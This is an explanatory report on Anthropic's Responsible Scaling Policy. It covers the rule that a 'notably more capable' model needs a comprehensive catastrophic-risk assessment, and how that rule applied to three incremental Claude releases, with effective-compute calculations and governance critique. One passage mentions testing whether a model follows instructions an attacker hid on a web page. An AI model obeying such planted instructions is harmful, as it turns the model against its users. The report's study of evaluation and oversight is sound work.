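# Anthropic's "notably more capable" test and three incremental Claude releases

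## The policy, the three releases and what was at stake

AI developers revise their models every few months, and each time they must decide whether to repeat their full tests for catastrophic risk or rely on what they found for an earlier model. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had a written rule for this from October 2024 until February 2026, when it rewrote the policy that contained the rule. A new model needed a comprehensive assessment, meaning the full set of tests and arguments about catastrophic risk, only if it was "notably more capable" than the last model that had one. Anthropic used a smaller check, the preliminary assessment, to decide whether it was.

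"Notably more capable" is vague on its own, so Anthropic tied it to a fourfold gain on a performance measure or six months' worth of improvements. Anyone outside the company who wants to check one of its decisions still has to work out how those thresholds apply to the model in question. Three releases make good test cases because Anthropic presented each at least partly as an upgrade to an existing model: Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) in October 2024, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025.

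### The Responsible Scaling Policy

The rule was part of the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic's voluntary policy for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks from its models. The company published the first version in September 2023, drawing on a framework from METR, an AI safety nonprofit. The policy's central promise is not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. The version relevant here, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), took effect on October 15, 2024. Anthropic's (2026) online version history lists two minor revisions, in March and May 2025.

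Under the policy, a model that reaches a Capability Threshold, a specified level of dangerous capability, requires a higher tier of safeguards. The tiers are called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) traces the idea to biosafety levels, the graded precautions that laboratories take with dangerous organisms. ASL-1 is for very basic systems such as chess-playing bots. ASL-2 was the default for every Claude model until May 2025.

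Each level covers deployment (stopping people from misusing the model) and security (stopping people from stealing its weights). The weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone would need them to run a copy of the model. Under ASL-2, Anthropic trains models to refuse dangerous requests and defends the weights against opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 is meant for more capable attackers, including criminal groups, terrorist organisations and corporate spies, but not state programmes that specifically target Anthropic. When Anthropic first put ASL-3 into practice, it added classifiers, separate programs that monitor conversations in real time and block help with weapons of mass destruction. It also limited how fast data could leave its secure systems, so that anyone copying the weights, which are a very large file, would be easier to catch.

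Before October 2024, Anthropic used "ASL" for both models and safeguards. Since then it has used the term only for safeguards, so "an ASL-3 model" is now shorthand for a model that Anthropic runs under ASL-3 protections.

### Two Capability Thresholds

The October 2024 policy has two Capability Thresholds, one of which concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A model reaches this threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background obtain and use such a weapon. For example, Anthropic considers someone with an undergraduate science degree, some money and a year to spend who wants to produce a dangerous pathogen. It compares what that person could achieve with full access to the model and with the online resources of 2023. If the difference is large enough, the policy requires ASL-3. The company concedes that the comparison is hard to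 make in practice, and it keeps its list of specific worrying capabilities confidential.

The other threshold concerns automated AI research. A model reaches it if it can fully do the job of an entry-level Anthropic researcher who works remotely, or if it dramatically speeds up AI progress. Anthropic put a number on "dramatically". It estimated that from 2018 to 2024 the effective scale of training grew about 35-fold per year, and it built that figure from three factors:

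- 4.2x a year from more computing power
- 2.8x a year from more efficient algorithms
- 3x a year from improvements after the main training run, which Anthropic labels an informal estimate

Multiplied together, these give roughly 35. The threshold is two years of such progress in one year, which is 35 × 35, or about 1,000-fold. Anthropic also set an earlier, less demanding checkpoint: the ability to carry out, unaided, a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Anthropic treats any model that falls short of the checkpoint as below the threshold too, and has to test for the full threshold only once a model reaches the checkpoint.

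Anthropic has set no threshold for cyberattacks and promised only to keep assessing them. In March 2025 it split the AI research threshold into two levels and added a CBRN threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme. The new CBRN threshold matters for Claude Opus 4.1, which already had ASL-3 protections when it came out, so the open question was whether it might need stronger ones.

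To keep a model at ASL-2, Anthropic must show that the model is far enough below the thresholds. If the company can't, it must act as though the model had crossed a threshold, even if nobody has shown that the model did.

### The three releases

| Model | Released | Predecessor | Main change | Safety document | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | October 22, 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Computer use, better coding | Model card addendum | ASL-2 |
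| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 24, 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | Extended thinking | System card | ASL-2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 5, 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Incremental gains | System card addendum | ASL-3 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) came out one week after the revised policy took effect. Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) presented it as an upgrade at the same price and speed. Its new feature was computer use, in which the model looks at screenshots, then moves the cursor, clicks and types. It still did this poorly, completing 14.9% of the tasks on OSWorld, a test of everyday computer work on which people manage about 72%. It made more solid gains in coding, where its score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from open-source software projects, rose from 33.4% to 49.0%.

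Anthropic gave this model the same name as the one it replaced, so "(new)" or "upgraded" is added to tell them apart. Users began calling it Claude 3.6, and Willison (2025), in *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*, gives that as the reason Anthropic skipped from 3.5 to 3.7. A reader looking for a safety document on "Claude 3.6" will therefore not find one under that name, and the jump in version number does not show how much the model improved.

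Claude 3.7 Sonnet introduced extended thinking, a mode in which the model writes out its reasoning at length before answering. Developers can set how much reasoning to allow. Anthropic trained the model to do this with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* (2025) describes the model in its standard mode as an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With extended thinking on, it does better at mathematics, physics and coding, among other things. Anthropic kept the model at ASL-2 but warned that its next one might well need ASL-3.

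Anthropic released that next model, Claude Opus 4, on May 22, 2025. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) records that it was the company's first deployment under ASL-3. The company had not established that Opus 4 had reached the CBRN threshold, but it chose the stronger protections as a precaution while it kept studying the question, which the policy allows.

Claude Opus 4.1 followed about eleven weeks later and kept the same precautionary ASL-3 protections. Its label reflects a decision about its predecessor, not a finding that Opus 4.1 had reached a new capability threshold. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.1* (2025) called it an upgrade on coding, reasoning and agentic tasks (in which a model works through many steps by itself), and promised "substantially larger improvements" within weeks. Willison (2025), in *Claude Opus 4.1*, reported that its score on the coding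 benchmark SWE-bench Verified rose from 72.5% to 74.5%, and thought the small version number suited the model.

The rise was two points, compared with nearly sixteen for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new). These gains alone are not enough to rank the releases, because the policy does not count benchmark points, and a point near the top of a test may be harder to gain than one near the middle. The policy also compares a model with the last one that underwent a comprehensive assessment, which may not be its immediate predecessor in the table.

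### System cards and addenda

Most of the public evidence about these releases comes from system cards, the documents a developer publishes with its models to report their capabilities and safety tests. Anthropic called its earlier ones model cards. The ASL-2 safeguards call for a card for each "significant" new model, whether or not the model needs a comprehensive assessment.

An addendum supplements an earlier card. Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum* covers Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) and the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, and refers readers to the original Claude 3 card for some of its methods. Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) covers Claude Opus 4.1 and similarly relies on Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Readers checking an addendum also need the earlier card, which often defines the tests.

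The addendum format alone does not show how much testing Anthropic did, because the policy does not tie addenda to any particular kind of assessment.

### What depends on the trigger

Under the policy, "no further testing is necessary" if a model is not notably more capable. The Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the Anthropic official who oversees the policy, may still order a comprehensive assessment.

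In a comprehensive assessment, Anthropic has to identify the most likely ways someone could cause a catastrophe with the model, then test whether the model has the skills they require. It has to put about as much effort into the tests as a realistic attacker would, and use versions of the model without the training that makes it refuse. It also has to forecast how much better the model might do before the next round of tests. The policy's target is to finish the assessment and the decision that follows within about a month.

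Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* shows how much labour testing can involve. In its human trials, participants had 12 hours over two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, while others also had a version of Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans, and the difference between the groups served as an estimate of how much the model helped. Deloitte's specialists also spent three days red-teaming the model, questioning it at length to see whether it could help with weapons development. Automated tests take much less work to repeat, but they can't show directly what a person would manage to do with the model's help.

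The trigger also determines who must review the results. After a comprehensive assessment, staff write a Capability Report setting out the evidence and their argument that the model is far enough from the thresholds. Internal reviewers comment on it, and the chief executive and the RSO then decide whether the argument holds. Before deploying the model, they must send their decision and the report to the Board of Directors and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with a role in Anthropic's governance. The policy doesn't require any of these steps for a model below the trigger.

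Anthropic also committed to publishing summaries of its Capability Reports when it deploys a model. Without a comprehensive assessment, there is no Capability Report to summarise. Anthropic promises "key information" about evaluation and deployment in general, but the policy doesn't specify whether that includes the result of a preliminary assessment.

Skipping an assessment can be reasonable. The blogger thezvi, in *Opus 4.1 Is An Incremental Improvement*, argues that there has to be some threshold, since nobody wants a hypothetical version 4.0.1 to need a full round of testing. Anthropic's earlier policy called for testing every three months, and the company found that this pace pushed its teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over thorough ones and over improving their methods. The ASL safeguards still apply to a model below the threshold, and Anthropic can run any extra tests it chooses.

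If an upgrade brings a model close to a threshold but Anthropic judges the upgrade too small to matter, the company may release the model with protections that are too weak. It would also have skipped the tests most likely to reveal the mistake.

### Required, done and explained

Anyone checking the releases against the policy has to ask separately whether the policy required a comprehensive assessment, whether Anthropic carried one out, and whether it published its reasons.

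Whether a full assessment was required depends on the trigger, the model's measured gains and the relevant dates, not on what happened afterwards. A company may run a full assessment that no rule demanded, out of caution or because it wants the data, so running the tests doesn't prove that the trigger was met.

Determining whether Anthropic carried out a comprehensive assessment means comparing the published tests and procedures with the policy's list. However, Anthropic also uses "comprehensive" in its everyday sense. In the Opus 4.1 addendum, for instance, it reports "comprehensive safety evaluations" of computer use and coding. These tested, among other things, whether the model would comply with malicious requests or follow instructions that an attacker had hidden on a web page. They are useful tests, but they are not a comprehensive assessment under the RSP.

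A long account of test results may show that a model is safe enough to release without explaining why Anthropic ran those tests, or why it thought it could have skipped them. To learn this, a reader needs a statement that names the baseline model and applies the trigger to the new one. Without that statement, an outsider might agree with the decision to release the model but be unable to tell whether Anthropic followed its own rule.

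## What the policy's trigger says and who applies it

The trigger is in Section 3.1 of the October 2024 policy. There Anthropic commits to a preliminary assessment that compares a model with "the last model that underwent a comprehensive assessment", known here as the baseline model. The new model is notably more capable if it meets at least one of two criteria:

- The fourfold criterion: the model is "notably more performant on automated tests in risk-relevant domains", by 4x or more in Effective Compute. This measure expresses a performance gain as the factor by which the baseline's training compute would have to grow to produce it.
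- The six-month criterion: "Six months' worth of finetuning and other capability elicitation methods have accumulated". Finetuning is further training after the main run, and elicitation means bringing out what a model can do, for instance with better prompts.

If the model meets neither, the policy requires no further testing unless the RSO orders it.

### The wording, clause by clause

Comparing each new model with the last one Anthropic fully assessed stops small upgrades from adding up unnoticed. Suppose Anthropic fully assesses a model and then releases three upgrades, each with 1.6 times the Effective Compute of the one before. The third has about 4.1 times the Effective Compute of the assessed model (1.6 × 1.6 × 1.6), so it meets the fourfold criterion. If Anthropic compared each upgrade only with its immediate predecessor, it could keep releasing upgrades of this size indefinitely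 without meeting the criterion.

The fourfold criterion counts only automated tests in areas that bear on the Capability Thresholds. Anthropic gives coding and science as examples. Better prose doesn't count, and neither do results from trials with human participants. The 4x refers to training compute, not to a test score four times as high.

The six-month criterion exists because people keep finding ways to get more out of a model after its main training. Besides finetuning, Anthropic mentions improved prompting and agent scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools and work through many steps. The company had no good metric for what all this adds, so it counts calendar time. After six months, even a slight improvement over the baseline is therefore enough, but before then the gain must reach 4x.

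Anthropic's estimates give an idea of which criterion an upgrade will meet first. Anthropic attributed 3x a year to post-training, which is roughly 1.7x in six months. At that rate, post-training alone would take about 15 months to produce a fourfold gain. At the full 35x a year, a fourfold gain would take under five months. These rough averages suggest that a newly trained, larger model will tend to meet the fourfold criterion first and a finetuned version of an old model will tend to meet the six-month criterion first, so dates matter a great deal for incremental releases.

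The trigger also covers existing models. If someone finds a much better way to prompt a model after its release, the model becomes more useful to an attacker even though its weights are the same, so Anthropic may have to assess it again.

The RSO may add an assessment, but Section 3.1 does not give the RSO the power to waive one that the criteria require.

For a model below the trigger, the company relies on the baseline's assessment, which is supposed to leave room for some improvement. The closing sentence of Section 3.1, that no further testing is necessary, is therefore not a finding that the new model is safe.

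Anthropic did not change this wording in either minor revision of the policy. In version 2.1, from March 2025, it changed the Capability Thresholds and some related commitments. In version 2.2, from May 2025, it amended a footnote about which insiders its security measures must guard against. The same trigger text therefore applies to all three releases.

The unchanged text fits Claude Opus 4.1 a little awkwardly, because the purpose of testing under Section 3.1 is to confirm that ASL-2 is still enough, and Opus 4.1 was already under ASL-3. However, when a model moves to stronger safeguards, version 2.2 also requires a check against the next set of thresholds, using the procedures of Section 3. Another passage provides for preliminary and comprehensive assessments to continue "as before" for later, more capable models. The sensible reading is that the trigger still applied, with the higher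 thresholds in place of the lower ones.

### What a comprehensive assessment demands

In a comprehensive assessment, Anthropic has to show that a model is unlikely to reach any relevant Capability Threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". "Widely accessible" covers techniques that a moderately resourced group could use without confidential information or a lot of custom infrastructure. The assessment allows for these techniques because, in the months after testing, a customer might finetune the model or a thief might steal and improve it. Anthropic concedes that the effects of future enhancements are very difficult to estimate.

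The policy breaks this down into four requirements:

1. Threat models. Besides mapping the likeliest routes to catastrophe, Anthropic must argue that it hasn't overlooked any other threat that carries substantial risk.
2. Evaluations. The tests must provide strong evidence that the model lacks the necessary skills. Staff have to explain the results and check that a low score reflects the model's limits, since a badly designed test can produce one too. They should include findings from outside evaluators where these exist.
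3. Elicitation. Researchers with the resources of a realistic attacker must be unable to get enough useful help from the model. At a minimum, they have to finetune it to follow instructions, use tools and refuse less often.
4. Forecasts. Staff estimate informally how far widely available elicitation techniques will improve, and how the model will do on the same tests at the next round.

A page of benchmark scores in a system card covers part of the second requirement and none of the first or fourth. The missing parts may exist in an internal report, but the scores alone can't establish that Anthropic did a comprehensive assessment.

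Anthropic wrote that it should "ideally" finish the assessment within about a month of the model becoming notably more capable, whatever the model's release date. Because of the word "ideally", a slightly late assessment isn't clearly a breach.

### Who decides and who checks

The chief executive and the RSO jointly decide whether the findings of a comprehensive assessment are sufficient. When the policy took effect, Anthropic announced that Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, would take over as RSO from Sam McCandlish, another co-founder and the chief technology officer. The RSO therefore oversees a policy that may delay the models of a company where he is also a senior executive.

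The Board of Directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the decision and the Capability Report before deployment, but the policy doesn't require their approval. Comments from internal and external experts serve mainly to improve later assessments. For high-stakes issues, the chief executive and the RSO will "likely" ask for comments before deciding. If a model is just below a threshold, the RSO may restrict further training to less than the usual 4x increase until ASL-3 protections are ready.

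The sign-off procedure in Section 3.3 begins only after comprehensive testing, so it doesn't cover a finding that the trigger was *not* met. Anthropic doesn't name anyone who must sign the result of a preliminary assessment, and it makes no specific promise to publish that result.

Some general duties come close. The RSO approves deployment decisions that rest on capability assessments, and a preliminary assessment is arguably a capability assessment. Staff can report suspected breaches anonymously, and complaints about the RSO's own conduct can go to members of the Board. About once a year, Anthropic has to commission an outside review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The reviewer could ask to see the preliminary assessments, but would check whether Anthropic followed its procedures, not whether its conclusions were correct. Anthropic had not settled which procedures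 the review would cover, and the policy doesn't commit it to publishing the review.

The policy therefore doesn't clearly require a system card to explain why a model fell below the trigger. Readers have good reason to be frustrated if a card omits the explanation, but Anthropic breaks no explicit rule by leaving it out.

Where the policy is unintentionally ambiguous, Anthropic follows the judgment of the RSO or the chief executive and aims to clear up the ambiguity in the next update. An outsider who thinks a reading of the trigger is wrong may still be unable to prove a violation, because the people who apply the rule also have the authority to interpret it. Anthropic updated the policy twice in 2025 without changing the trigger's wording, so either nobody had treated that wording as ambiguous by then, or Anthropic had not clarified it as the policy intends.

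### How the rule changed from version 1.0

The first version of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, did set the assessment intervals people usually attribute to it: a 4x increase in effective compute, or three months. It had no preliminary assessment to decide whether the main one was necessary.

| | Version 1.0 | Versions 2.0 to 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute interval | Every 4x jump, including during training | 4x or more over the baseline model |
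| Time interval | Three months | Six months |
| Cheap first check | Easier danger tests, with harder ones if there are warning signs | Whether the model is notably more capable |
| Safety margin | Anthropic aims for 6x in effective compute | No fixed size; informal forecasts instead |
| Results for the Board and Trust | All evaluations of dangerous capabilities | Comprehensive assessments, before deployment |

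Anthropic's *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* describes how the company applied the first version of the policy. Anthropic tested frontier models before deployment once they reached 4x the compute of the last model it had tested. It also retested its most capable model every three months to account for better finetuning.

Version 1.0 also let Anthropic begin with a simple check, such as a multiple-choice test about a particular danger, and skip the harder tests if the model did badly. That check tested directly for dangerous ability, whereas the newer preliminary assessment measures how much the model has improved and how much time has passed. A model can therefore be close to a threshold and still fall below the trigger if the baseline was also close to the threshold.

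The 4x interval between tests was originally part of a safety calculation. Anthropic aimed to design its tests to give warning while a model was still 6x in effective compute below the dangerous level. In the worst case, a model might narrowly avoid triggering the warning at one test, then grow by 4x before the next. Because 4x is less than the 6x margin, the model would still be a factor of 1.5 below the dangerous level.

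In October 2024 Anthropic dropped the 6x margin but kept the 4x interval because, it said, the science of testing models was not mature enough to predict confidently how large the margin should be. That is a fair reason, but the change removed the original justification for the 4x interval. Whether a 3.9x gain is small enough to ignore now depends on how far below the threshold the baseline was, and Anthropic has only informal forecasts of that.

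As for the time interval, Anthropic wanted its teams to stop rushing. On its updates page, Anthropic listed four ways in which it had fallen short of the first version's requirements:

- It had finished its most recent evaluations three days after the three-month interval ended.
- It had replaced the sample tasks in its test of autonomous ability without updating the policy, which one reading of the rules required.
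- Some evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers.
- In one domain, it had not designed the tests to establish the 6x margin.

Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk. It had used the extra three days to improve its elicitation, which supports its case that a tight schedule could make testing worse. The missing techniques are more serious, since a test that doesn't bring out a model's full ability can make a dangerous model look harmless. Anthropic thought the risk of a substantial underestimate was low, and promised to track such gaps in future.

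The company concluded that it needed more flexibility in its policies and better tracking of its compliance with them. The longer interval provided the flexibility. Anthropic could now wait six months for the trigger and then take about another month, so completed assessments could be roughly seven months apart.

### When do the six months begin?

Anthropic also stated that the new policy "clarifies the ambiguous definition of the evaluation interval", which it does in part. The interval now determines when an assessment is due, and the target of about a month covers the time to finish it. A three-day delay in finishing would no longer be a lapse. But the policy has no explicit starting date for the six months.

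Suppose Anthropic finishes testing a baseline model on March 1. The chief executive and the RSO accept the Capability Report on March 20, and the company releases the model with its system card on April 10. An upgrade is ready on September 15. By then, six months have passed since the end of testing, so Anthropic owes the upgrade a comprehensive assessment if the period starts there. If it starts at the decision or the release, six months haven't passed and the upgrade may not need one.

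The end date is just as uncertain. Anthropic might count up to the day it finishes training the upgrade, the day it runs the preliminary assessment or the day it releases the model. If it released this upgrade on October 12 and counted up to that date, more than six months would have passed under any of the readings above.

Counting from the end of testing best fits the purpose of the rule. The assessment covers the model with the finetuning and elicitation available at that time, and the criterion is meant to capture progress made since then. Counting from release would ignore any progress made while the company wrote its report and prepared the launch. Counting from publication would be even worse, because a company could gain time by publishing late.

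Outsiders often know only the release dates. These are good enough if the gap is two months or ten, but if it is close to six months, the answer may depend on internal dates that Anthropic hasn't published.

Section 3.1 refers to the last model that underwent a comprehensive assessment, without specifying that the policy must have required the assessment. On a plain reading, a voluntary assessment that meets all four requirements sets a new baseline and restarts the clock. This is reasonable, since Anthropic would otherwise gain nothing under the rule by testing early.

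A smaller set of tests shouldn't restart the count toward the next comprehensive assessment. If it did, Anthropic could run a few tests every five months and put off that assessment indefinitely. If Anthropic tests a release extensively but doesn't state whether the tests amounted to a comprehensive assessment, a reader can't be sure of the baseline for that model's successors.

The word "last" can also cause trouble, because it refers to time and not to ability. If Anthropic's most recent comprehensive assessment was of a small model, the policy, read literally, makes that model the baseline for the next large one. The large model would then meet the fourfold criterion more easily, which is the cautious outcome. But the six-month period would also have restarted, even though nobody had recently reassessed the company's strongest model. The earlier practice of retesting the most capable model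 every three months avoided this problem.

### The objection to "routinely"

The policy also leaves a gap in the timing, because Anthropic promises to test its models "routinely" without defining how often. Zach Stein-Perlman, who compares AI companies' safety commitments, objected to this when the policy came out. He pointed out that if "routinely" meant every two months, Anthropic could check a model after five and a half months, find that it wasn't yet due for a comprehensive assessment, and not check again until seven and a half months, past the six-month mark. He wanted Anthropic to promise a comprehensive assessment at least every six months.

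This puzzled an Anthropic employee, who thought the policy already contained that promise. Stein-Perlman agreed that the company surely intended a maximum of six months, but complained that he couldn't point to a sentence that clearly committed it to one. He said this made it harder to compare Anthropic with other companies or hold it to its word. The policy's text better supports Stein-Perlman, but the employee's reply is evidence that at least one person at the company understood the rule as a limit on the time between assessments, whatever the size of the improvement.

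Stein-Perlman thought the length of the interval was fine for the time being, but he was more worried about the period when models would be closer to being dangerous. At that point he would prefer that companies test the finished model before each release rather than rely on an assessment from some months earlier, though he acknowledged that this would delay releases and tempt companies to rush the tests.

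He also thought that the decision procedure was little more than the chief executive and the RSO deciding for themselves, and he wanted strong outside auditing. Another Anthropic employee replied that no outside organisation could yet do this. Staff at METR, the nonprofit whose framework Anthropic had drawn on, agreed that their own capacity was limited but thought that companies' reluctance to share access and information was the bigger obstacle. Even a capable auditor would need that access to check a preliminary assessment, since the company may never share the evidence for it publicly.

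### Four questions for any release

To check a particular release against the trigger, a reader can ask:

1. Which model was the baseline? It should be the last one with a comprehensive assessment, which may be older than the model that the new release replaced. If Anthropic doesn't name it, the reader has to look through earlier system cards for an assessment that meets the four requirements.
2. Was the gain 4x or more in Effective Compute? The best evidence is a figure from Anthropic, together with the tests behind it. Ordinary benchmark scores can suggest whether the gain was large or small, but they don't convert directly into Effective Compute.
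3. Had six months' worth of finetuning and elicitation improvements accumulated? This depends on the dates of the baseline's assessment and of the new model. If the gap is close to six months, the reader should try more than one starting point and see whether the answer changes.
4. Did the RSO use the discretion to order an assessment? Anthropic doesn't have to announce such an order, so it may lie behind any full assessment that the company carried out without giving a reason.

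## How a fourfold gain in Effective Compute could be measured

The 4x figure is the hardest part of the trigger to check from outside Anthropic, although it looks the most exact. Anthropic defined Effective Compute in a footnote, called its measurement "an open research question" and did not commit to a method. The footnote still gives enough detail to work out how to measure it, and researchers outside the company have published similar measurements since 2023.

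### Compute and scaling trends

A model's training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Performance tends to improve fairly regularly as developers use more compute to train larger models on more data. Over a wide range, each doubling of compute adds about the same number of points to a test score. This pattern is called a scaling trend, and it looks roughly like a straight line on a chart where every doubling takes up the same width.

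Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Its *compute vs accuracy* plots models' scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions, against their estimated training compute. Above 10^24 FLOP, scores rose about 12 percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute. A tenfold increase is about 3.3 doublings, so scores rose about 3.6 points per doubling.

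Developers also find better training methods, which let them reach the same score with less compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes this as shifting the whole curve to the left by some factor. Effective Compute combines growth in training compute with these improvements in methods. If a company doubles its training compute and makes its methods twice as efficient, the new model has four times the Effective Compute of the old one.

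The policy states the gain as a multiple of the baseline model's training compute. Anthropic planned to measure it on a weighted mix of datasets, but the policy gives neither the datasets nor the weights.

### Reading the factor off a curve

A measurement along these lines has four steps:

1. Choose automated tests that bear on the Capability Thresholds, ideally before seeing the new model's results.
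2. Run the tests on several models that differ in training compute but otherwise resemble the baseline, and fit a curve of score against compute.
3. Run the same tests on the new model, under the same conditions, and find the point on the curve that matches its score.
4. Divide the compute at that point by the baseline's compute.

Suppose a baseline model scores 50% on a coding test and an upgrade scores 59%. If scores on this test rise 6 points per doubling of compute, the 9-point gain corresponds to 1.5 doublings, or about 2.8x (2^1.5), which is below the fourfold threshold. If scores rise only 4 points per doubling, the same gain corresponds to 2.25 doublings, or about 4.8x, and Anthropic must do a comprehensive assessment of the upgrade.

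The flatter trend gives the larger factor because a developer needs far more compute to gain 9 points on a test where extra compute helps little than on one where it helps a lot.

For a gain of g points and a slope of s points per doubling, Effective Compute has grown by a factor of 2^(g/s). Fourfold is two doublings, so a gain meets the criterion only if the slope is g/2 points per doubling or less. For a 9-point gain, that limit is 4.5. At Epoch's slope of 3.6 for GPQA Diamond, a model would need to gain about 7.2 points.

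This check is useful because outsiders rarely know the slope for Anthropic's own models. With only two scores, a reader can still halve the difference and judge whether the slope is likely to be above or below that figure.

### Noise, ceilings and the choice of tests

Small errors in the scores produce large errors in the estimated Effective Compute factor. Epoch's GPQA table includes two Meta models with the same estimated training compute, Llama 3-70B, which scored 38%, and Llama 3.1-70B, which scored 45%. At 3.6 points per doubling, this 7-point gain corresponds to a factor of about 3.8x, just short of the trigger. But if the errors in the two scores are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 4.3 points, and a change of one standard error in either direction gives a range from about 1.7x to almost 9x. Averaging over more questions and more tests would narrow the range,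 and Anthropic can do that more easily than an outsider with a few published scores.

The slope is also uncertain. Epoch's trend covers models from many companies, and these models differ in data and methods as well as compute. Anthropic could estimate the slope by training a series of small models with the baseline's recipe, but an outsider has to use a slope from other models, which may not fit.

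The straight line also fits poorly at both ends of a test's score range. Below 10^24 FLOP, most models in Epoch's data did little better on GPQA Diamond than random guessing, and some did worse because they misunderstood the question format. Near the top, the test becomes saturated. Models already answer nearly everything they can, so more compute hardly raises the score. If the slope there is half a point per doubling, one extra point counts as a 4x gain. Once a model outscores everything on the curve, there may be no point on it that matches the model's score. The break-even check should therefore use the slope near the baseline's score, not an average over the whole test.

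Whether an upgrade reaches the fourfold trigger can also depend on how the tests are weighted, which the policy doesn't specify. Suppose an upgrade's gain is equivalent to three doublings of Effective Compute on coding (8x) and half a doubling on science (about 1.4x). If the two count equally, the average is 1.75 doublings, or 3.4x, which is below the trigger. If coding counts twice as much as science, the average is about 2.2 doublings, or 4.5x, which is above it.

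Even a fair average may leave out what matters for safety. The forum post *forecasting future gains due to post training enhancements* attempted a forecast with a similar metric and found that the metric relied on an ill-defined "average task". It recommended studying performance directly on benchmarks relevant to dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's restriction to risk-relevant domains partly addresses this, but ordinary coding and science tests are only rough proxies for the ability to build a weapon or automate research.

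### The study linked from the policy

The footnotes to this part of the policy link to a study that makes nearly the same calculation. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) compares techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training, such as teaching it to use a web browser. Other researchers had tested these techniques on different benchmarks, so the paper puts their results on a common scale, the "compute-equivalent gain". This gain is C′ divided by C, where C is the training compute of a model that uses the technique and C′ is the estimated training compute that a model without it would need to get the same score.

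They ran no experiments, and the published data they used was often only enough for a lower bound on the gain. For example, one team had a model generate 100 solutions to each maths problem and trained a second model, a verifier, to pick the best. With the verifier, a model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) beat a model with 175 billion parameters without one. The larger model had taken about 26 times as much compute to train, so the gain from the verifier was more than 26x.

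The estimate for a later improvement to verifiers used the slope of score against training compute. The new technique added 8 points to a maths score, while about 200 times more training compute added 20 points. Assuming each doubling of compute adds the same number of points, the technique was worth 200^(8/20), or about 8x compute. The break-even check gives a consistent result. An 8-point gain is worth more than 4x compute if each doubling adds less than 4 points, and here 200x is about 7.6 doublings, so each added about 2.6 points.

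| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Where it varied |
|---|---|---|
| Finetuning a model to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine | Over 20x on factual, maths and date questions | No significant gain in translation |
| Putting a few solved examples in the prompt | Over 26x on SuperGLUE, a language test | About 2x on two other tests |
| Prompting a model to reason step by step | About 9x or more on several tests | 1.2x to 2x on most tests with newer models |
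| Picking the best of 100 solutions with a verifier | Over 26x on maths problems | Measured on one benchmark |
| Improving how AlphaCode, a coding system, learns from examples and selects programs | About 6x on coding problems | Measured on one benchmark |

Most of the techniques gave gains above 5x, so a single one could provide a fourfold gain on a favourable test. They also needed little compute, with finetuning typically taking less than 1% of the compute used for the original training. A company could therefore produce a model that is 4x better by this measure without a large new training run, if post-training gains count.

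Davidson and colleagues had little confidence in the individual figures, and the results for step-by-step reasoning show why. Their first estimate came from a family of Google models trained on too little data for their size. Extra compute had improved those models less than it should have, which inflated the estimated gain. With a newer family and mostly less mathematical tests, the gain fell to between 1.2x and 2x on seven of eight tests. On the eighth, the larger model scored worse than the smaller one, so the slope was negative and the method produced a meaningless 0.05x.

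At the other extreme, a straight-line fit implied that finetuning on scientific text, combined with choosing the most common of many answers, improved performance on one maths benchmark as much as using 1.2 million times the compute. They thought some of their estimates of this kind were implausibly high. They also warned that researchers tend to publish the benchmarks on which their technique does best, and that the method fails when a model without the technique can't do the task at all. The last problem particularly affects agents, since many of their tasks need tools that a model on its own doesn't have.

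### Gains from reasoning training

The techniques in the 2023 study were mostly narrow. Developers train reasoning models to work through a problem at length before answering, which raises scores on a much wider range of tests. Epoch AI's August 2025 *quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates how much extra compute would produce the same gain. It fits a curve to the scores of OpenAI's GPT models, using an S-shape because scores flatten at the top and bottom, then finds where the reasoning models fall on that curve.

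On GPQA Diamond, OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, matched what GPT-4o would have achieved with about 9 times the pretraining compute. Yet Epoch thought such reasoning models had probably taken less than 20% more compute to train than the models they were built on. For the step to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Epoch's central estimate of the gain was about 10x, with a range from 1x (no gain) to 100x (far above the fourfold trigger).

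The gain is hard to measure partly because these models do better the longer they think. A tester who allows more reasoning gets a higher score, and therefore a larger factor, from the same weights. The factor also depends on the test. For one model, the gain on a set of maths competition problems was four times the gain on GPQA Diamond, so switching tests made as much difference as the entire fourfold threshold. About a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch looked at showed essentially no improvement from reasoning.

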